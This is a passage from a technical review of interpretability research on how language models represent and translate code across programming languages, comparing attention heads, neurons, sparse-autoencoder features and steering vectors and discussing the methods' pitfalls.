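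The task is nearly the same as translation, although the researchers don't call it that, because the model has to turn a program in one language into an equivalent one in another. The model received the target language only after the state had formed, so the state could not already contain the translated code. Two of the four algorithms for each model were invented, so the models are unlikely to have simply recalled a known solution.

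The state could still be a compressed copy of the original text. To check this, Christensen and colleagues repeated the test with the same language on both sides. With the example visible, Gemma 4 31B copied it word for word in 39 of 40 trials. With only the inserted state, it wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 trials but never reproduced the example exactly. The state evidently represented what the program does independently of the original wording. RWKV-7, however, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials. This model compresses everything it has read into one running state, so the transfer would also have included information about the text itself.

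The researchers chose algorithms that the models handled well without looking back at the example, so we can infer little from the success rates about programs in general. They also moved a large block of activations at once. The result is good evidence that these models can carry a program's behaviour from one language to another internally, but it doesn't identify the features or neurons that do so.

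## Do programming languages share internal mechanisms?

Several studies have looked for individual heads, neurons and features that serve more than one programming language. Most of these studies had models read code or fill in a missing piece of it, so we can't assume that a model uses the same parts in the same way when it translates.

Variable types are a good example. All three of these lines create an integer called `x`:

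| Language | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Python | `x: int = 5` |
| Java | `int x = 5;` |
| Go | `var x int = 5` |

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) describes two ways a model could keep track of such types. It could have a separate mechanism for each language, learned from code in that language, or it could have a single mechanism for all of them, with earlier layers handling the differences in syntax.

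A single mechanism shared across languages would make translation easier, because a type that the model read in Java would already be in a form it could use to write Go. With separate mechanisms, the model would also need links between languages. For the 14 languages that Tao and colleagues tested, it could need up to 182 links, one for each direction between each pair.

### Attention heads for variable types

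North and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry a variable's type to its name in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They generated code in Python, Java and Go. For each language, they listed the heads whose highest attention weight at the variable's name was always on its type. Every model had some heads that were on all three lists. A head can attend only to earlier tokens, and Python and Go put the type after the name, so in those languages the heads presumably attend to the type when the variable's name appears again.

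So some heads do the same job in all three languages. But North and colleagues discarded any head that was on only one or two lists, so their search can't show how much language-specific heads contribute.

They then trained classifiers to read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name. Each classifier learned from one language and was tested on all three. Finally, they switched off the shared heads and tested the same classifiers again:

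| Model | Same language | Other languages | Python to Python, heads off | Java to Java, heads off | Go to Go, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 95–100% | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 95–100% | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100% | 72–99% | 44% | 98% | 91% |

With the heads turned off, accuracy on other languages fell to between 20% and 75%. The Java and Go classifiers mostly still worked on their own language, perhaps because they could still use traces of its syntax. If so, these models have both shared and language-specific ways of representing types.

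The Python classifiers lost much more accuracy on their own language. North and colleagues suggest that the models might convert other languages into a Python-like form in their early layers, though they say this needs more investigation. The suggestion doesn't fit well with Kargaran and colleagues' alignment scores, in which Python matched the other languages less well than C# did.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. The word `int` is the same in all three languages, so a head that only copies this word would let a classifier work across languages without any general representation of types. Types with different names, such as Python's `bool` and Java's `boolean`, would make a better test. North and colleagues also report no comparison with switching off random heads, and they tested only classifiers, not the models' own predictions.

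### Correcting type errors across languages

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested the models' own predictions in Python and TypeScript, which both let programmers leave out types. The models had to fill in a missing type, as in `def is_palindrome(s: ___):`, where the right answer is `str`.

For each model, they started with real GitHub programs for which the model predicted the right type. They then made random edits that didn't change what the program does, until the model got the type wrong. The edits renamed variables or types, or removed other type annotations. In one case, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` changed StarCoderBase 1B's prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.

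Errors like this could mean that a model only associates certain names with certain types. Or it may have a more general way of inferring types that the edited program fails to trigger. To test the second explanation, the researchers calculated a steering vector from hundreds of pairs of programs:

v = average of [a(original program) − a(edited program)]

Here *a* is the residual stream in a given layer at the last token before the missing type. They added these vectors to five adjacent layers while the model processed other edited programs that it had previously got wrong.

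They tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When the programs contained all kinds of edits, steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of the errors in TypeScript. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. Putting two edited programs with their correct types in the prompt had little effect by comparison. However, the comparison is uneven, because the steering vectors came from hundreds of programs.

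Vectors from one language also worked in the other. The 2025 paper shows this for all five models in graphs, and an earlier version, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact figures for StarCoderBase 1B. The table shows the share of errors that each vector corrected:

| Edits | Language tested | Vector from the same language | Vector from the other language | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | Python | 90% | 85% | 10% |
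| Types renamed | TypeScript | 75% | 77% | 11% |
| Annotations removed | Python | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| Annotations removed | TypeScript | 41% | 36% | 31% |
| Variables renamed | Python | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Variables renamed | TypeScript | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| All edits | Python | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| All edits | TypeScript | 51% | 34% | 11% |

Lucchetti and Guha's claim that steering across languages is nearly as effective as steering within one holds when the edits only rename types. Across all edits, vectors from the other language achieved only a little over half the improvement over a random vector that same-language vectors did (11 versus 20 percentage points in Python and 23 versus 40 in TypeScript).

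When the edits only renamed variables, even vectors from the same language did little better than random ones. This is a weakness, because a model that infers types from how a program uses its variables shouldn't depend on their names.

It is also unclear what the vectors represent. The original programs were probably in the models' training data, while the edited ones look unusual. The vectors might therefore partly represent "this is ordinary code" rather than "work out the type". To check, one could test whether the same vectors also correct errors in an unrelated task, such as predicting a function's name.

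Steering was less effective when the model's wrong answer was still a valid type, only less precise than the expected one, such as `dict` in place of `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer of the wrong answers when more of them were valid (a correlation of −0.69). The vectors seem to make a model predict a type that fits the program, but don't determine how precise it is.

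A shared mechanism for types would be especially useful for translating Python into C++, but neither study tested this.

### Neurons for a construct and neurons for its keyword

A model also has to recognise constructs such as loops and imports. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, searched for neurons that respond to 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, using Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. A neuron that is active in every `for` loop might respond only to the word "for", which also appears in comments. Wilam separates the two possibilities in four steps:

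1. Write 50 prompts that contain the construct and vary everything else, such as loops over a list, a dictionary or a range. Write another 50 in which the keyword appears elsewhere, for instance in a comment, a string or a variable name.
2. Record the output of every feed-forward block at the last token of each prompt. Count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5. (Wilam's "neurons" appear to be the numbers in the block's output, and not the units inside the block.)
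3. Find the neurons that are active in all the prompts with the construct, and those that are active in all the prompts with only the keyword.
4. Remove the keyword's neurons from the construct's neurons.

Suppose neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are active for every loop, and neurons 3, 4, 5 and 9 whenever the word "for" appears elsewhere. Only neurons 1 and 2 are then specific to the loop, so the loop's "concept fraction" is 2/5, or 40%. The actual averages were much lower, at 7% for Python and 22% for Rust in Qwen, and 10% and 20% in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes the higher values for Rust to its stricter syntax, which makes constructs easier to distinguish from other uses of their keywords.

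This removes neurons that respond only to the keyword, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. Some of the remaining neurons could be responding to executable code as opposed to comments and strings.

Wilam then compared seven pairs of constructs that do the same job in Python and Rust. The sharing score is the number of neurons specific to both constructs, divided by the number specific to the one with fewer, averaged over the layers:

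| Construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |

Wilam counts a pair as shared if its score is above 10%. By this standard, DeepSeek shares neurons for all seven pairs, and Qwen for all but function definition, which uses `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust.

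However, Wilam doesn't say how much sharing to expect by chance. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons, of which 300 are specific to the Python construct and 400 to the Rust one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 30 neurons (300 × 400 / 4,000), or 10% of the smaller set, which is already at the cutoff. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so DeepSeek's higher scores could be partly due to larger sets.

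Another of Wilam's tests provides a rough baseline. In layer 14 of Qwen, randomly chosen Rust constructs had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.112, which means that two constructs share about 20% of their neurons on average if their sets are the same size. Qwen's average score for the seven Python-Rust pairs is also 20%. The comparison is inexact because the baseline comes from one layer and one language, but it suggests that a score of 13% or 15% is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The scores for iteration, branching and loop control are more convincing. A proper baseline would use scores for mismatched pairs, such as Python loops and Rust imports.

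To test whether the neurons matter, Wilam switched them off for seven constructs, in Qwen only and only for Python. A construct passed if this did more damage in prompts with the construct than in prompts with only its keyword, and if the difference was larger than when the same number of random neurons were switched off. `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` passed clearly. Function definitions and `for` loops passed by small margins, and `break` failed because random neurons produced a larger difference.

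Even the clear effects were small. For `import`, the difference was 0.054 in log-probability, or a relative drop of about 5% in the probability of the right token. Wilam did not switch off the neurons that Python and Rust have in common, so there is no evidence yet that the model depends on them for either language.

### Where models agree and disagree

The two models were moderately similar in which constructs had the most neurons of their own. Wilam ranked the constructs by concept fraction in each model, and the correlation between Qwen's ranking and DeepSeek's was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order.

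These neurons were concentrated in different layers in the two models. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the concept fraction was highest around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it was highest in layers 6 and 7 for both languages. Wilam describes this as a gap of 12 to 13 layers, although the gap for Rust is closer to 10 or 11.

Part of the gap could come from the method, which uses the same cutoff of 0.5 everywhere even though activations are larger in some layers and models than in others. In Qwen's last layers, nearly all neurons pass the cutoff. Wilam also found that nine Rust keywords related to types and traits, such as `Copy` and `Iterator`, activate many of the same neurons in Qwen, with an overlap of 0.535, but detected no such group in DeepSeek.

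Yin and colleagues, whose work on neurons specific to one language the previous section described, also measured which layers of two models represent the same program most similarly across languages. Like Kargaran and colleagues, they used the cosine similarity of average activations. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and in layers 31 to 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

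In the same layers, simple classifiers were worst at identifying each token's grammatical role, such as whether it belongs to a loop or a function definition. Yin and colleagues conclude that these middle layers represent what a program does more than how it is written. The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this than Kargaran and colleagues' alignment scores, because unrelated programs can also have similar average activations.

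Yin and colleagues also identified neurons that matter for all five of their languages, making up 0.9% of the neurons in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. With these neurons switched off, neither model solved any programming problems in any language. With the same number of random neurons switched off, Llama still solved 8% to 21% of the problems, depending on the language, and Qwen solved 22% to 50%. However, the neurons may not be specific to code, because a model that lost neurons it needs for writing any text would also fail in every programming language.

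The neurons specific to C++ are more informative, because switching them off also lowered the success rate on Java, from 49% to 32% in Llama and from 77% to 59% in Qwen. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 42% and 76%. Switching off the Java neurons had a much smaller effect on C++, lowering its success rate by only 4 to 5 percentage points in each model. Java therefore depends on neurons assigned to C++ in both models, but the models differ in whether JavaScript depends on those assigned to Python.

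### Features that respond to several languages

Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used SAEs with up to 34 million features, provides an early example of a feature for several programming languages. According to a summary titled *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, one feature was active on errors in code in different languages but not on typos in prose. The errors included dividing by zero, adding a string to an integer and writing to a null pointer. The summary doesn't list the languages.

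When Anthropic's researchers strongly activated this feature and asked Claude for the output of a correct Python program, it replied with an error message. The feature can therefore affect how the model interprets code, at least when its activation is unusually strong.

The "code error" label may still be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that it may fit only the feature's strongest activations. If weaker activations serve other functions, switching the feature off would also damage abilities unrelated to errors.

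Later work gives another reason for caution. According to *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), Tahimic and Cheng (2025) found that SAE features that predict whether code is correct need not be effective for steering.

Vasson and colleagues studied the roles of variables. In the running example, `i` is a "stepper", because it goes through a predictable series of values, while a variable that adds up a total is a "gatherer". They trained classifiers on the activations of five models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to recognise 11 such roles in C, C++, JavaScript and Python. The classifiers had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the best single SAE feature and 0.50 for chance.

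This shows that information about a variable's role is present, but not that it has the same form in every language. Vasson and colleagues did not train a classifier on one language and test it on another. Even a classifier trained on several languages worked much better for some than for others. It ranked a stepper above another kind of variable 97% of the time in Python but only 68% of the time in JavaScript (chance is 50% for both).

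Some features are also active outside code. One in Gemma 3 4B is active on loop variables and on the phrase "the i'th color" in ordinary text. Such a feature could help a model recognise the same loop in Java and Python.

Removing features rarely changed a variable's role without breaking the program. Across three Gemma models, removing them made the expected role disappear in 244 of 387 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 21 of those 244. This result was not clearly better than removing random directions.

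### Combining a function with a language

The most direct evidence for shared mechanisms comes from models that write code. Besides transferring example programs between languages, Christensen and colleagues tested whether a model represents what a program does separately from the language it should be in. If so, its internal state should be close to a sum:

state ≈ common part + function + language + strategy

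The strategy is a choice between methods, in this case a loop or recursion, where a function calls itself. The researchers predicted that the difference between two functions should then be the same in every language. A made-up example with two dimensions shows why:

| Language | Sum of the digits | Product of the digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Rust | (1, 7) | (3, 7) | (2, 0) |

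Suppose the model's state for adding up digits in Python is (1, 2), where the second number stands for the language. Adding the average difference from Java and Rust gives (3, 2). The language number is unchanged, so the model should now write a Python program that multiplies the digits. If each language had its own mechanism, the differences would probably point in unrelated directions and their average would be of little use in Python.

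Christensen and colleagues tested this with four functions in ten languages. They described a function in the prompt, changed the resulting state, and stopped the model from looking back at the description while it wrote. Changes calculated only from other languages generally worked almost as well as changes from the language being tested. (They never tested the method on programs in Python, because it is the models' default language and would have inflated the results.)

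The researchers also started with a prompt that specified neither a function nor a language, then added one change for the function and another for the language. The models usually wrote the right function in the right language. Adding a third change for the strategy made the task much harder. The method failed in Pythia 6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

These results come from favourable conditions. Christensen and colleagues chose the three of 26 models that were best at writing code without looking back at the description, plus RWKV-7, and used only functions that the models could write this way. They also described each function in the same words for every programming language, which they think contributed to the high success rate.

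The parts are not fully independent either. In one case, the researchers took the change from recursion to a loop from Haskell prompts and applied it while Gemma was writing Java. Gemma produced valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell than the loop it wrote when asked directly. The change evidently carried some information about the language it came from.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models further on a single invented algorithm, written only in Python. The models could then write the algorithm in some other languages. This would be hard to explain if each language had a separate mechanism, unless the models first recalled the Python version and then translated it.

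Failure on such a test doesn't prove that a model has separate mechanisms, however. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers on artificial data in which eight "languages" expressed the same three functions. One could attend only to the last eight tokens, so it had to pass information forward through the text. The other could attend to the whole text. Both predicted the data about equally well, but combining a function with a language succeeded 99% of the time in the first and 9% in the second. The second model had little need to store this information at the positions the researchers changed, since it could normally attend to the original text. It may have represented the functions in a shared form elsewhere.

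## Why do methods name different features for the same ability?

Four researchers could study the Java-to-Python prompt in the same model and each name something different as the source of its ability to translate. The findings below are hypothetical, but each resembles a result from another task:

| Unit | What a researcher might find |
|---|---|
| Attention head | Ten heads, some of which signal "translate" and others "Python" |
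| Neuron | Several hundred neurons, including some that make `range` or `def` more likely |
| SAE feature | "Rewrite this in another language" and "Python code comes next" |
| Whole direction | One vector that makes the model write Python when added after a bare Java line |

All four could be right, because heads and feed-forward blocks add vectors to the same residual stream, and a vector can be divided up in many ways. Suppose the model adds (4, 2) to the stream at the last "Python:". One researcher describes this as a single direction. Another finds that one head added (3, 0) and a second head added (1, 2). A third runs an SAE and gets two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 4 and 2. All three descriptions add up to the same vector, so we can't use the sum to choose between them.

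Heads and neurons also play different roles in the computation, since heads move information between positions and neurons don't. The selection rule matters even when two methods use the same kind of unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Python neurons picked by the entropy test and those picked by the score based on prediction error had very different effects on the model's programs.

SAEs give different features even when researchers train them on the same activations, which is more worrying than a difference between methods.

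### Different random starts

Barez and colleagues describe the problem by supposing that a model really does build its activations from a fixed set of features:

h = D\*z\* + ε

Here D\* contains the true feature directions, z\* contains their strengths, and ε is noise. The features are identifiable if training an SAE recovers D\* and z\*, apart from their order and scale. The SAE can recover them when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. When many directions are similar, different combinations of features can produce the same activation, as "Python loop" and "Python" plus "loop" did in the earlier two-dimensional example. Language models probably have many similar directions, because many of the properties they represent are related.

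Many different dictionaries may therefore reconstruct the activations about equally well. SAE training starts from random numbers, and these affect which dictionary it produces. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs with the same design and training data often share fewer than 50% of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot.

If a researcher finds ten features for code translation in one dictionary, a second dictionary might contain only about five of them. Those five would probably include a feature for Python but might not include one for Rust's range syntax. Training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur would make the list more reliable, but it takes more compute and could discard rare features that the model uses.

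Random starts also make SAE designs harder to compare. The three designs that Hoang and colleagues tested gave different numbers of features for word translation, but two runs of the same design might also differ.

Other methods besides SAEs have this weakness. Méloux and colleagues argue that poor identifiability helps explain why interpretability results vary so much and often fail to generalise. They mention a similar problem in neuroscience, where research groups given the same brain scans and the same question reached different results.

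### Larger dictionaries split features

A larger dictionary can replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting can be an improvement, as in an example from Barez and colleagues where a feature that fires on "bank" in any sense splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it can also produce a feature that merely detects the word "bank".

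Splitting happens because SAE training favours using few features at a time. A small dictionary has to reuse its features in many combinations, but a larger one can give a common combination its own feature, so that one feature is active instead of two.

Here is a hypothetical case for code translation:

| Prompt | Active in the small dictionary | Active in the large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | "translate code", "Python" | "translate code to Python" |
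| Java to Rust | "translate code", "Rust" | "translate code to Rust" |
| Features shared by both prompts | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Both columns describe the same model, but a researcher using the small dictionary would conclude that it has a general feature for translating code, while one using the large dictionary would conclude that it has a separate feature for each target language. A claim that a feature is general therefore means little unless it comes with the dictionary size, and preferably with results from several sizes.

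It also helps to compare the directions of features instead of just counting how many are shared. Let t, p and r be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "translate code", "Python" and "Rust". If the large dictionary's two features are (t + p)/√2 and (t + r)/√2, their cosine similarity is

(t + p)·(t + r) / 2 = t·t / 2 = 0.5

Two unrelated features would score about zero. So the common part is still there, even though the two prompts have no features in common.

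This complicates Kharlapenko and colleagues' view that they found narrow detection features because their SAEs had limited capacity. A larger SAE might well contain the missing general feature, but it might also split the narrow features further.

### Specific features absorb general ones

Sometimes a dictionary contains a general feature that fails to fire in cases where it should. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It may stay inactive on "short" because another feature fires instead, one specific to that word, whose direction already includes part of "starts with S". Researchers call this feature absorption.

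Sparsity is again the cause. Let (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about the word "short", so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). If the SAE has a separate feature for each, it needs both, each at strength 1. If the "short" feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of about 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty in older SAEs from 2 to about 1.41 times its coefficient, and it leaves room for another feature in a TopK SAE.

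In code translation, absorption would be most likely for common language pairs. Suppose a dictionary has a general "translate code" feature and a "translate Java to Python" feature that has absorbed its role for that pair. The general feature would then fire for Java to Rust and Go to PHP, but not for Java to Python, so switching it off would leave Java to Python translation unchanged. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses no general signal for that pair.

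One way to detect absorption is to train a linear classifier for the general property and look for inputs where the classifier responds strongly but the general feature is inactive. If another feature is active on those inputs and its direction resembles the classifier's, that feature has probably absorbed the general one. For code translation, the classifier would learn to recognise translation prompts across many language pairs.

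### The wrong sparsity setting mixes features

Researchers also have to decide how many features should be active per token on average, a number they call L0. In a TopK SAE, this is k. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, since fewer active features are easier to read but reconstruct the activations less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong one learns the wrong features.

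They first tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. One experiment had five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE with the correct features but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, its versions of the other four features each came to include some of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, each of the four came to include a *negative* amount of it.

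A small invented example shows why training does this. Let (1, 0) stand for "Python" and (0, 1) for "loop". Half of the activations are (1, 0), and the other half are (1, 1). Suppose the SAE can use only one feature, and compare two possible directions for it:

| Direction | Squared error on (1, 0) | Squared error on (1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python" only, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mostly "Python", some "loop", (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

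The mixed direction has a lower average error, so training moves towards it. A researcher who looked at the passages that activate this feature would probably still label it "Python".

In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the L0 to 5. The trained SAE had an average error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 also mixed features but left many of them correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every one.

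Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers used indirect evidence. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features and different L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then tested how well a few features could detect known properties of text in over 100 tasks. Detection was best at an L0 of around 200. At lower L0 values, the features also became more similar to each other, as one would expect if many of them had taken on parts of the same properties. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

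Still, 200 is only a rough target. With an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single setting may not suit every feature. In one Gemma layer, the similarity between features also changed little over a wide range of L0 values.

These errors could be especially common in code, where properties are strongly correlated. Python code tends to have colons at the ends of lines, `def`, and names like `do_something`. If L0 is too low, a feature labelled "translate to Python" could include some of each, plus a negative component for curly brackets.

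### SAEs against simpler methods

Two studies from 2025 raised doubts about whether SAE features are useful. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, both found that SAEs did worse than methods trained on labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features could detect properties of text. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used a benchmark called AxBench to test steering, and concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

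In AxBench, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while working in a concept such as baseball. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for its fluency (a), for following the instruction (b) and for including the concept (c). The total is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero. A method that puts baseball into every sentence but ruins the grammar therefore scores zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt did much better than using SAE features. It also beat LoRA, which trains small additional weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

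Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that much of the problem came from how the features were chosen and labelled. AxBench had used labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with the features that fired most reliably on its posts. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

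To steer Gemma 2 9B, they set a feature's strength to a fixed value α at every token and kept the part of the activation that the SAE couldn't reconstruct. This is the same as adding a multiple of one direction:

x′ = x + (α − z)d

Here z is the feature's current strength and d is its direction. The SAE therefore mainly contributes a list of candidate directions, and the steering itself could use another vector in the same way.

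Steering with features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA. Prompting still scored higher, so the reply doesn't show that SAEs beat every simple method. On the concept rating alone, however, most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original study and did not test LoRA on their new labels. Prompting did better on the new labels than on Neuronpedia's, probably because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas the original study used one strength for all of them. Because they kept only the best matches, they showed that a dictionary contains some features that work well, but not that it contains the one a researcher is looking for. A topic like baseball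 is also much easier to identify from tagged posts than a task like translating code.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain the poor results of steering with SAEs. But Jørgensen and Hansen got good results with only about 10 or 11 active features per token, and found that sparsity made little difference, so poor selection and labelling seem to explain most of the AxBench result better. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen chose 50 matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, which could have let them avoid the badly mixed ones.

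### The return to neurons

Using neurons as features avoids some of these problems because neurons are part of the model. Researchers don't need to train a separate dictionary, so everyone who studies the same model starts with the same list of neurons.

Researchers had turned away from neurons because most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. According to Cammarata, researchers on a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, Anthropic researchers argued that SAE features were a cleaner unit. They had also considered designing models with sparser activations, but found counterexamples in which neurons still mixed concepts.

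Cammarata's own estimate for Qwen3-32B is very different. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron separately. About 90% of these neuron-sign pairs have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata counts this as a single job that has grown, though a stricter reader might count two. Cammarata also warns that the percentages change with the cutoff for weak activations, and treats them as a rough guide.

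Tigges and colleagues used a test that depends less on such definitions. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "Python loops" would score well even if the neuron also fired on every Python condition.

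Both studies mostly describe neurons one at a time. Even if each neuron has a clear role, an ability such as translation could depend on thousands of them, none of which has "translation" in its description. For example, one neuron might respond to the upper limit of a loop, and another might make the model more likely to output `range`.

Shone and Dunlap studied this question for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So even when something is spread over many neurons, researchers may be able to understand it by interpreting each neuron individually. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If the same holds for code, one could collect all the neurons that add "Python", whichever layer they are in.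 But a model can look up a fact, whereas translating a loop requires a series of steps, and the neurons for those steps may be harder to interpret.

Arora and colleagues studied an example closer to a procedure, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Agreement is also spread over many units, but few enough to read through. It is still a single choice between two forms of a word, while translating a function involves many different choices. The counts from inneratom-ai are much larger, up to 286,000 neurons per token in the largest Gemma 3 model, but they don't contradict the figure of 100 because they cover everything the model predicts at that token.

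The same reply raises doubt about how specific the neurons are. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, or experts. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because it sends similar tokens to the same expert. A neuron could look like a Python neuron only because its expert receives mostly Python. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether this happens in the Qwen model.

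Neurons can also split as models grow. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, a small model's code-translation neuron could correspond to several narrower neurons in a large model. That split would reflect a real difference between the two models, whereas SAE features can split even when the model stays the same.

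In practice, neurons seem to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

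Researchers at Anthropic don't all describe neurons the same way. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as units that contribute to several features depending on the context. They also point out a difficulty that would remain even with a perfect list of features. To find out how one feature affects another, a researcher can multiply the direction that the first writes by the direction that the second reads:

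connection = d₁·r₂

Because of superposition, unrelated features often appear connected. Anthropic's researchers found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Even if researchers agreed on the features for "translate code" and "Python", they would still have to work out which of those features' apparent connections the model uses when it translates.

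## What would show that a feature carries a general ability?

Suppose a researcher has a candidate for "translate code" from the Java-to-Python prompt, whether it is a head, a neuron, an SAE feature or a direction. There are four claims to make about it, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| It is active when the model translates. | Compare its activation on translation prompts and on similar prompts without translation. |
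| Adding it makes the model translate. | Add it to a prompt that doesn't ask for a translation. |
| The model needs it to translate. | Remove it and run the translated programs. |
| It does the same job in general. | Repeat the interventions with new programs, wordings and language pairs. |

The last claim can be false even if the other three are true. For example, a feature that stores only the correspondence between Java's counting loop and Python's `range` could pass all three tests on such loops but have no role in translating C into Rust. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "this feature controls a capability" as a causal claim that needs separate justification before anyone extends it to new settings.

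Function vectors for antonyms show the same gap in real models. In their test with the word "salty", Opiełka and colleagues also used a function vector from French word pairs. In Llama 3.1 70B, this vector mostly raised the probability of "su" and "dou", presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, rather than "sweet". It causes the model to give an antonym but also carries the language of the prompts it came from. The top ten function-vector heads and the ten heads whose outputs were most similar across layouts shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B and none in the three other models.

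### Steering by an unused route

An intervention can produce the right output through a part of the model that is normally idle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called this a dormant parallel pathway. Suppose the state at one position is (0, 0) in a Java-to-Rust prompt and (2, 0) in a Java-to-Python prompt, and later layers ignore the first number and add twice the second to the score of `range`. Copying the whole Python state into the Rust run therefore does not change that score.

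Now the researcher copies only the part of the difference that lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The state becomes (1, 1), and the score of `range` rises by 2. The second number is the same in both prompts, so the model never uses it to tell them apart, even though the higher score makes it look as if this direction carries the target language. The other part of the difference, (1, −1), would have lowered the score by 2.

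Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this cancellation is general. The effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

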